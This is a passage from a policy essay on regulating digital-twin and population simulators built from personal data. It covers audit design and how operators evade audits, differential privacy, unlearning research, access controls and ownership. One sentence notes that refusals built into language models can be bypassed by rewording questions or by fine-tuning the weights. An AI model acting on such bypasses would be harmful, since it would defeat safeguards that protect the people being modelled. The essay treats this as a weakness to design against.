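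They were not unusual. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported almost 50 requests by May, none of them successful. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a mid-September talk at which the researcher Katrin Weller said that regulators still had not approved any request for internal data. Weller also found that the data catalogues platforms must provide were superficial, which makes it hard to know what to ask for. Strict checks are reasonable for data this sensitive, but after nearly eleven months nobody had managed to use the right of access, so it did not yet constrain platforms much.

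The right may soon cover a general assistant, ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026, and it must comply with the additional rules by January 2027 (National Law Review, *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Researchers could then try to request data on what its memory stores about Europeans, if they can connect the request to a risk the law recognises, such as harm to elections or fundamental rights. Neither the council nor a company like Simile has enough users for the law to apply.

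The AI Act gives access mainly to authorities. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts, and demand access to the models through an interface or to their source code. For high-risk systems, national authorities will be able to see documentation and training data, and source code if other checks prove insufficient. Operators of these systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, so an annual auditor may find that half the year's logs have been deleted. Most of these duties start only in December 2027.

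A code of practice under the Act also calls for developers of the most capable models to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues suggest this access could range from queries with minimal information for a minor update to full internal access for a model with much greater abilities. The code concerns dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons, so a developer could comply without anyone checking how a client's simulator treats the people it represents.

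Data protection authorities have broader powers over a simulator built on personal data. Under the GDPR, they can carry out audits, enter premises and demand any personal data or information they need, whatever the operator's size. They can use these powers only if they know the simulator exists.

### How audits fail

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much deception they could detect. An audit at the lowest of their four levels takes a few weeks, costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000 at a leading AI company, and relies heavily on what the company says. One at the next level costs $1 million or more and can catch negligence or a gap between policy and practice, but not a sustained effort to hide something. The two highest levels are meant to catch deliberate concealment, but in January 2026 the researchers judged neither feasible yet. An auditor of a small simulator has less to examine,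 but still has to plan for an operator that cheats.

The simplest way to cheat is to edit the log. A tamper-evident log reveals edits by giving each entry a digital fingerprint, calculated from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing one entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the council sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body every hour, the auditor can detect any later change to the entries up to that point.

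This doesn't prove that staff logged every question in the first place. To test that, the auditor can have colleagues ask questions through ordinary accounts, then check whether those questions appear in the log. The planted questions must look abusive, since an operator hiding misuse would have no reason to remove harmless ones. If someone has removed a tenth of the abusive-looking entries at random, the chance that 30 planted questions all remain is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The auditor can also compare the log with the vendor's bills, which may show more questions than the log does.

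Even a complete log misses queries to a copy of the model that the council runs elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which tracks the use of processors to find large undisclosed runs. It works less well for simulators, because a small network like life2vec or one of Itkin's formulas uses too little computing power to stand out. Staff who have exported a score for every resident can also look up names in a spreadsheet, and the log won't record those lookups. Auditors should therefore look for bulk exports, downloads of the model's weights, and accounts used to ask the same question about every profile.

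When the operator pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Warning signs include the operator choosing the samples, the auditor earning much of its income from one client, and the operator changing auditors after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. For higher levels of audit, they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

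Companies pay for their own audits under the Digital Services Act, but auditors can still find against them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, so an honest audit does not by itself change what a company does.

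An insurer or police force may use a simulator only internally, so outsiders can't query it and the people it represents may not know to complain. An audit limited to released products will miss it. Bonagiri and colleagues call a model of a person built without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent a "shadow twin". Signs of a hidden model may appear in purchase contracts, cloud computing bills, job advertisements and decisions that staff can't explain. Employees may know more than this evidence shows, and Brundage and colleagues propose protecting and rewarding those who report concealment.

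An audit can expose the people a model represents. If an auditor tests whether the system will name likely protesters and it does, the auditor now has a list of them. Asking about volunteers and invented residents is safer, as is recording only whether the system answered. The log of past queries is also sensitive, since it may show that an official asked whether a particular woman was pregnant. Auditors can read the log on the operator's premises, using temporary accounts that record what they open. Taking files off the premises or publishing results for a group as small as three people also puts privacy at risk.

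### What outsiders can verify about an unwilling operator

Outsiders can often prove that an operator did something, even if it doesn't cooperate. Two shoppers whose accounts differ in only one fact can compare prices to show that a seller uses that fact to set them. In Europe, people can request their own data, including inferences about them, and a group of customers can compare what they receive. Researchers can sometimes reverse engineer an app, as Human Rights Watch did with the one officials use in Xinjiang.

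A regulator can compel companies to hand over data that outsiders can't get. TikTok, X and Meta challenged demands from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, for extensive figures on user activity and the moderation of harmful content. LBC's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* reports that the companies argued collecting the data would cost millions of pounds, but the High Court ruled against them. The companies still compile the figures themselves, a problem that a European Commission official also raised about the Digital Services Act, according to Alliancy. The official suggested checking internal data against advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents.

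If an operator refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do when a company withholds its accounts. An auditor could then report that the council's claim about named residents is unverified, and a buyer or regulator could treat the claim as false until the council provides evidence. This works when the operator needs a clean report to win a contract or keep a licence.

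No outsider can prove that an uncooperative operator has no hidden copy of the model, kept no exported list and never asked the model a forbidden question. Inspectors with full access could make such violations less likely, but they could still miss a file of scores for 200,000 residents, which fits on a memory stick. The problem is worst when the operator is a security service, which may control the records and face no regulator able to demand them.

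## Limiting what the model holds, who may question it and what may be done with the answers

Audits find misuse after it has happened, if at all, whereas limits can prevent some of it. If a council's simulator holds no records of individual residents, no employee can copy a list of likely protesters from it. Limits on what a model holds work even if its operator is dishonest, but they also remove useful answers. Limits on who may question the model and what they may do with the answers keep it more useful, but someone has to enforce them.

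### Collecting less and keeping records apart

The simplest limit is to leave data out. This reduced accuracy only slightly for the Stanford twins and rather more for life2vec. A developer can measure the loss by removing one source at a time, retraining the model and testing it again. An operator that wants to keep tax records in a model of medicine use should have to show how much worse the predictions are without them.

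Removing a field doesn't remove the information if other fields reveal it, as the inferences from filtered ChatGPT histories showed. A developer who deletes religion from a data set should therefore train a classifier to predict religion from the remaining fields, and report how often it succeeds.

An operator can also keep data sets apart, for example by giving each resident one code in the pharmacy records and an unrelated code in the tax records. Nobody can then check whether poorer patients skip more refills. A trusted body can recover much of the benefit of linked data by linking the two sets for one study and then destroying the link. Separation fails if the records share enough detail to match people without a code, or if a government orders agencies to combine them, as the United States did in 2025.

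A third option is to model groups instead of persons. The pharmacy could no longer telephone the customers most likely to stop, but it could still predict how many refills it will sell. Group statistics can still expose individuals, though. The textbook chapter *Inference Control* calls anonymisation "an aspirational term", and the survey *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* covers ways of recovering private details from statistics that look harmless. For example, a pharmacy might publish the number of customers in a village who take an HIV drug. If the number falls from seven in May to six in June, and only one resident moved away in between, the neighbours can make a good guess at that resident's diagnosis.

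### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against this kind of attack. It limits how much any one person's data can affect what an operator releases:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

M is the procedure that produces the result, such as a published count or a trained model. D and D′ are any two data sets that differ only in one person's data, and S is any set of possible results. The smaller the number ε (epsilon), the more the guarantee protects people.

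At ε = 1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.7. If a result would have a 10% chance without Ana's record, it has between a 3.7% and a 27% chance with it. Someone who starts out 50% sure that her record is in the data can become at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

For a household of four, the limit is e⁴, or about 55, so the same observer could become 98% sure that the household's records are in the data. A fact that the whole family shares, such as an infection, is therefore much less protected than a fact about Ana alone.

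To provide the guarantee for a count, the operator adds a random number whose typical size is 1/ε. At ε = 1, the published figure is within three of the true one 95% of the time. That is enough to blur the difference between seven HIV patients and six, but hardly matters for a city with 4,300. The difficulty is that the values of ε add up over successive answers. If an operator wants a total of 1, it has to divide that total among all the questions it will answer:

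| Questions answered | ε for each question | 95% of counts are within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3,000 |

More careful accounting reduces these errors for long series of questions, but they still affect small communities the most. An error of 30 is trivial in a national total but makes a count of 40 patients with a rare disease useless. Developers can train a whole model this way by capping each person's influence on every adjustment of the weights and adding noise. The model then has the most difficulty learning patterns that only a few people share.

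A vendor's claim to use differential privacy means little unless the vendor gives the total ε over all releases and says whether it protects a person or a single entry. If a pharmacy protects each refill at ε = 1, the limit for a customer with twelve refills is a factor of e¹², or about 163,000, which is practically no guarantee. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a vendor may promise that nobody can re-identify a person in its database, and it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help buyers assess such claims.

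Even a strong privacy guarantee doesn't prevent true inferences about groups, and its supporters don't want it to. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* discusses a method that predicts people's ethnicity from their names and where they live. Researchers could still learn how these are related from US census data protected by differential privacy. The article compares this to learning that smoking causes cancer. A study can establish that whether or not any particular smoker takes part, and a rule that prevented such findings would prevent most medical research.

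This defence is convincing for people in the data, but it offers little to those who stayed out of it. In the pharmacy example, 900 customers agreed to interviews and 100 refused. Suppose 300 of the 900 once refilled a prescription more than ten days late, and 180 of those later stopped taking the medicine. If noise shifts each count by up to three, the pharmacy's estimate of the risk of stopping after a late refill stays between 58% and 62%. The pharmacy can then apply that estimate to a customer who refused an interview but also refilled late. Only a limit on what the pharmacy may do with its predictions would help that customer.

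### Removing a person from a trained model

Differential privacy also doesn't remove a person's data if they later request deletion, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. The reliable way to remove it is to retrain the model without it. Because retraining can be expensive, researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records. Tests in 2025 and 2026 give little reason to rely on these methods.

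In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned small language models on 1,000 documents and then tried three methods of removing 200 of them. A successful method had to meet three conditions. An attacker had to be unable to distinguish the removed documents from ones the model had never seen. The model's fit to the removed documents had to worsen at least half as much as it would after retraining, while its fit to the other documents changed little. Its general prediction error could rise by no more than 10%. None of the methods met all three conditions in any setting tested.

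They also found that the usual test can mislead. A score of 0.5 means that an attacker does no better than chance, but one model that they had retrained without the documents scored 0.257. An auditor who trusted that score would have wrongly accused the developer of failing to delete the documents. The score was apparently off because the comparison documents were of a different kind. With better-matched documents, it was 0.523.

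Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026), in *REMEDI*, tested unlearning on real hospital records, using models that predict patients' diagnoses. In one experiment they removed 128 of about 30,000 training records. A crude method, which trains the model to get those records wrong, cut the model's score on new patients from 0.60 to 0.06, where 1 is perfect. With a gentler method called SCRUB, the model scored 0.62, close to the 0.58 of a retrained model. But its score on the removed patients rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.65, while retraining lowered that score to 0.60. The attacker's test could not show whether SCRUB had worked, because it had barely detected the records even before removal. SCRUB was also one of the methods that failed Gulati and Wunder's test.

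Removing a whole person is harder than removing a document, because a model can reach the same person by many routes. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) taught models about 60 invented people through pictures and text, then tried to remove five of them. These are the shares of questions that one model answered correctly:

| | Direct questions about the five | Piecing the five together from clues | Direct questions about the other 55 |
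|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about anyone | 10% | 24% | 10% |
| After learning about all 60 | 99% | 71% | 100% |
| After a selective removal method | 45% | 76% | 94% |
| After the most thorough method | 12% | 24% | 9% |

The selective method more than halved direct recall but left the model slightly better at identifying the five people from relationships and other clues. The thorough method erased the five along with everyone else.

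Many tests also make removal look more complete than it is because they check only the model's most likely answer, according to *Leak@k* (2025). If a model reveals an address in 1% of its answers, someone who asks 200 times has an 87% chance of getting it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes other ways to recover removed facts, such as repeating key words in the question. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) reports that models that no longer produce the information may still hold traces of it internally. And if a model no longer has Diego's diagnosis but still has his prescriptions, it can infer the diagnosis. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore counts a fact as removed only if the model can't infer it from what remains.

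Assistants with memory can also retain deleted information outside their weights. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted invented secrets in conversation histories and then deleted the original entries. Probes could still recover about a fifth of the secrets because the system had also written summaries. Rewriting the summaries halved that share, and deleting every record that depended on the original entries reduced it to zero.

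Developers can make deletion easier by keeping personal details in separate files that a model reads when needed, as the prompted Stanford twins do. They can also divide people into 20 sets and train a small model on each, so that only one model needs retraining when someone withdraws. However, each model then learns from fewer people. A vendor that does neither but promises to delete people from the weights without retraining should have to compare the result with a retrained model.

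### Limiting who may ask, and how

A secure environment lets people analyse records without taking them away. Statistics Denmark, which holds the registers behind life2vec, gives about 4,500 users from 500 institutions access, according to *Improving access to microdata for researchers* (ISI World Statistics Congress, 2025). It has since connected its system to the country's high-performance computers while keeping control of the data (GÉANT, *Denmark*, 2026).

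Under Statistics Denmark's *Rules for working with microdata*, users may not try to identify anyone in the data, including themselves. They may not photograph the screen or work on a train, and they must report any breach. Statistics Denmark's *Rules on transfer of analysis results* requires at least three observations behind every cell of a table, or five for some registers, and readers must not be able to work out hidden figures by subtraction. Users may not transfer out anything calculated for one individual, even without a name, which would include a list of each person's predicted risk of death.

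Software scans each file that a user wants to take out. Staff check some of the files that the software flags or can't scan, some of those larger than one megabyte, and a random 10% of all transfers. Users remain responsible for what they export, and colleagues have a strong reason to watch one another. Aarhus University's *Guidelines and Criteria for use of Microdata from Statistics Denmark* (2024) warns that a breach can get a researcher excluded permanently and, at worst, the whole research environment excluded for a time.

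These checks deter careless and opportunistic users better than determined ones. A small file that the scanner doesn't flag has a 90% chance of leaving unchecked, and a phone photograph of the screen may leave no trace. The rule of three was designed for tables, and there is no obvious way to apply it to a model's weights. NHS England avoids that problem by keeping the trained Foresight model inside its environment along with the records. But the dispute over Foresight was about its purpose, and secure storage doesn't resolve whether a project should exist. Such environments mainly burden researchers, who work more slowly and can't share data with outsiders who might find their errors.

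An operator can also set a minimum group size for questions, such as 50 people. Suppose an official asks how many of the 60 people in a street would join a protest, and the simulator answers 14. The official then asks about the 59 people other than Mrs Hansen, and it answers 13. Both groups are large enough, but the difference between the answers reveals that the model predicts Mrs Hansen would join. To guard against this, the software can compare each question with earlier ones, including those from other accounts, or add noise to the answers. Larger minimums protect people better, but they prevent planners from asking about small villages or patients with rare diseases, the groups they may already know least about.

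Refusals built into a language model take little effort to add but are easy to bypass. Employees can reword a question, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. A fixed menu is much harder to get around. If staff can choose only a district, an age band and a proposed policy, they can't enter a name. They also can't ask useful questions that the designers didn't foresee.

Finally, several institutions can share control. If a sensitive question needs approval from any three of five trustees, and each has an independent 10% chance of approving an improper one, the chance that an improper question is approved is below 1%. This also delays urgent work, and it fails if one minister appoints all five trustees. England's family doctors share control of their patients' records with NHS England, and that shared control helped the doctors get Foresight paused.

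### Limiting what people do with the answers

The law already limits the reuse of personal data, but an operator can define the purpose so broadly that almost any reuse is allowed. For example, "improving health services" could cover nearly any question, while "choosing sites for dialysis clinics by 2028" would exclude most. Bonagiri and colleagues want the purpose to be enforced through tags on the data, access controls and contracts with later recipients.

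Some questions should be banned whatever the declared purpose, such as which named residents would join a union. Brixen's *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (2023) reports that the life2vec researchers set a similar limit on their own model, saying that privacy and bias needed deeper study before anyone used it to assess an individual's risk of disease. An operator can reword a banned question, so the ban should also cover the decisions that the answers would inform. A benefits office barred from using predictions to choose whom to inspect could not then get around the ban by renaming a fraud score.

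Expiry dates address outdated models and purposes that no longer apply. A rule could require an operator to delete its twins after two years unless an independent board renews them. Deletion makes long-term comparisons harder and adds the cost of rebuilding. Renewals can also become routine, as with England's pandemic collection of GP records, which outlasted its expected end by more than four years. Destroying an encryption key on a set date is harder to postpone quietly, but any unencrypted copies remain readable.

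The people a model represents can also act as a check on it if they have the right to see, correct, contest and retire their twins. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that people should be able to challenge a prediction without proving in technical terms that it is false. Diego could object that his twin is out of date, that his clinic used it without permission, or that it doesn't represent him. He could also have it switched off, subject to requirements such as keeping medical records.

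Each of these rights raises a problem. Diego can't read an embedding, so his clinic would have to show him the twin's main claims and its answers to important questions. To correct a mistake, he may have to disclose more about himself, which would make the twin more revealing. If retiring his twin means waiting longer for treatment, he has no real choice. People can't contest a model they don't know exists, so operators would first have to tell them about it.

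### Two proposals for combining the limits

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for letting a simulation inform policy:

1. **Do not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs.** Such a simulation should play no significant role unless the developers have worked with the communities to produce the data that calibrate it, checked it against their reported experience and disclosed the differences between people that it can't capture. Otherwise the developers should restrict it to other groups and say so prominently in the policy record.
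2. **Do not simulate populations without their participation.** Those affected should help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions before anyone builds the model. Before it informs a recommendation, they should receive the results in plain language and have a formal chance to contest the interpretation.
3. **Do not simulate without accountability.** The official record should name who made each important choice, somebody other than the commissioning body should control validation, and people harmed should have a defined way to seek redress.

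Participation can uncover errors that no data set would reveal. Residents may know, for instance, that people avoid the nearest clinic because it shares a building with the police. When a model disagrees with a community's reports, both accounts should be investigated, because people often misjudge their own behaviour, as EY's respondents apparently did about their parents' wealth managers. Luo and colleagues go too far in wanting any such disagreement to count as a failure of the model. Leaving out groups whose simulated behaviour the developers can't validate can also harm those groups, since a ministry that plans clinics without simulating migrants may build none where they live.

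Bonagiri and colleagues concentrate on models of individual minds. They would treat such a model as high-risk if, for example, it is used without meaningful consent, targets vulnerable people, or serves an institution rather than the person it represents. They propose ten requirements, which are meant to apply together:

| Requirement | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Layered consent | Diego agrees separately to data collection, modelling, simulation, intervention, action in his name, sharing and reuse |
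| Enforced purposes | Software blocks an insurer from opening a model built for treatment |
| Tests of validity | The clinic checks whether a "motivation" score really measures access to transport |
| Audit logs | Staff can reconstruct which prediction influenced which treatment |
| Labels on proxy actions | Recipients know when a twin wrote a message in someone's name |
| Contestation | Diego can dispute an inference and the use made of it |
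| Revocation and retirement | He can pause, narrow or switch off the twin |
| Independent review | Outsiders examine risky simulations, even if the clinic doesn't call them research |
| Availability and refusal | Poorer patients can get useful twins, and refusing one doesn't cost anyone treatment |
| Limits on institutional power | Employers and campaigns face caps or bans on some large-scale uses |

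Few patients will want to make seven separate consent decisions, and a clinic could easily turn them into a form that everyone signs. Requirements that don't depend on the patient's attention, such as blocked uses and independent review, are therefore likely to protect more people. Both proposals also rely on an operator that obeys the rules or can be forced to. A security service or a company with a secret model could ignore the rules, so some people want to change who may own such models.

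### Public ownership, wide access or prohibition

The strongest argument for public ownership is that governments already hold many of the most useful records and can forbid their use for profit. A legally independent statistics office could answer questions from ministries, companies and researchers under the same rules. In Denmark, a public body offers wide access to detailed records without giving out copies. Bonagiri and colleagues also mention public provision as a way to ensure that people who can't pay still benefit from useful twins.

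The objection to public ownership is that a government may be the operator people most need protection from. The authorities in Xinjiang could detain the people their platform flagged, which is a more serious harm than a shop overcharging a customer. Public ownership removes the profit motive, but it also places the model closer to the police, the tax authority and the immigration service. It is defensible only if the body that holds the model can refuse a minister's request and have a court support the refusal.

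Opening the model to rivals and citizens would weaken any one operator's advantage. Opposition parties could test a minister's forecast, patients' groups could search for errors, and a small pharmacy could plan as well as a large chain. Forecasts would also no longer seem authoritative merely because nobody else could check them.

However, the same access also helps abusers. Luo and colleagues give the example of a simulated crowd at a large event, which organisers could use to find blocked exits and improve evacuation, but an attacker could use to cause the most harm. Giving more defenders access doesn't necessarily offset this danger, because an attacker needs only one exit that the organisers failed to protect. Equal access also doesn't create equal power, since a rich campaign can act on answers that a poor one can't afford to use. And once developers publish a model's weights, they can't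 recall them if someone finds a dangerous use. Giving the public answers about large groups, through an interface that the holder can close, keeps much of the benefit with less of this risk.

Prohibition is simple to enforce, because an inspector who finds a banned model has found a violation and does not have to read ten million questions put to it or judge anyone's motives. The case for prohibition is strongest where accuracy makes the harm worse, as with a model that identifies future protesters. No amount of validation or participation would make that model acceptable, and deleting it is safer than promising not to use it.

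A ban could also rule out models that benefit the public, such as epidemic simulations like Cornell's or a model of medical histories that might reveal side effects no single hospital would notice. Broad bans are hard to define because the same next-event model could be used to plan hospital beds or to pick out expensive patients. Governments tend to exempt their own security services, so a ban could leave the public without such models while the most powerful operators keep theirs. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest banning the use of cognitive twins for political manipulation, but leave open which other uses should be banned outright.

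Combining a narrow ban on the worst uses with public ownership of group-level models and wide access to their answers avoids the most serious objections to each remedy alone. This combination still needs institutions that can say no to a government, and a country without them would be safer if nobody built the individual-level model.

### A health ministry's model of ten million residents

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many people would stop taking their medicines if it raised the prescription charge, and where it should open new clinics. Its contractor proposes building a digital twin of each of the country's ten million residents from medical, pharmacy and tax records. Officials could question the twins from their desks.

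Neither question requires that. An independent statistics office could link the records under temporary codes, train a model of groups and delete the linked file. Officials would choose questions from a menu, and the office would add noise to the answers. At ε = 0.1, a count would be within 30 of the model's figure 95% of the time. One question could cover every district without using more of the allowance, because each resident lives in only one district.

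With a total ε of 1 a year, the office could answer ten such questions. If it renewed that allowance every year for the same records, the limit after ten years would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it would also need a lifetime total. These limits would address the main risks to different degrees:

| Risk | Limits that address it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An official looks up a neighbour | No individual twins; a fixed menu of questions | The statistics office's own staff can reach the source records |
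| Someone works out a patient's illness from the answers | Noise, a total ε and minimum group sizes | Weaker protection for households and poor figures for small villages |
| Police or insurers ask for the model | A separate holder and a narrow purpose in law | Parliament can change the law |
| The ministry publishes only the forecast it likes | A public register of every run; outsiders can repeat them | The ministry still decides which policies to test |
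| The model is wrong about poor patients | Their participation in the design, and a trial of the higher charge in some districts | Those who skip treatment may also avoid the trial |
| A resident wants to leave | Regular retraining without that person's records | Patterns from similar people still apply to them |
| Drug companies find the districts that would tolerate higher prices | A ban on using the answers to set local prices | They may learn the same pattern from their own sales |

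The office would need to plan for withdrawals from the start. If 1% of residents withdrew each year, it would receive about 270 requests a day. It couldn't retrain the model for each one, but it could retrain it every three months and tell people how long they might have to wait.

The ministry may later want to help individual patients, for example by having someone call those likely to stop treatment. That does require predictions about named people. Each family practice could run a small model for those of its patients who agree, and the ministry would receive only the number of calls made and the number of patients who continued treatment. A data breach at one practice would then expose a few thousand people instead of ten million.

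The hardest risk to address is a future government that wants to use the records against some residents. It could repeal the purpose limit, replace the trustees and order the statistics office to cooperate. If the office has deleted the linked file after each use and never built individual twins, that government would have to link the records and train a new model first. This could take months and involve many officials, any of whom might refuse or warn the public.
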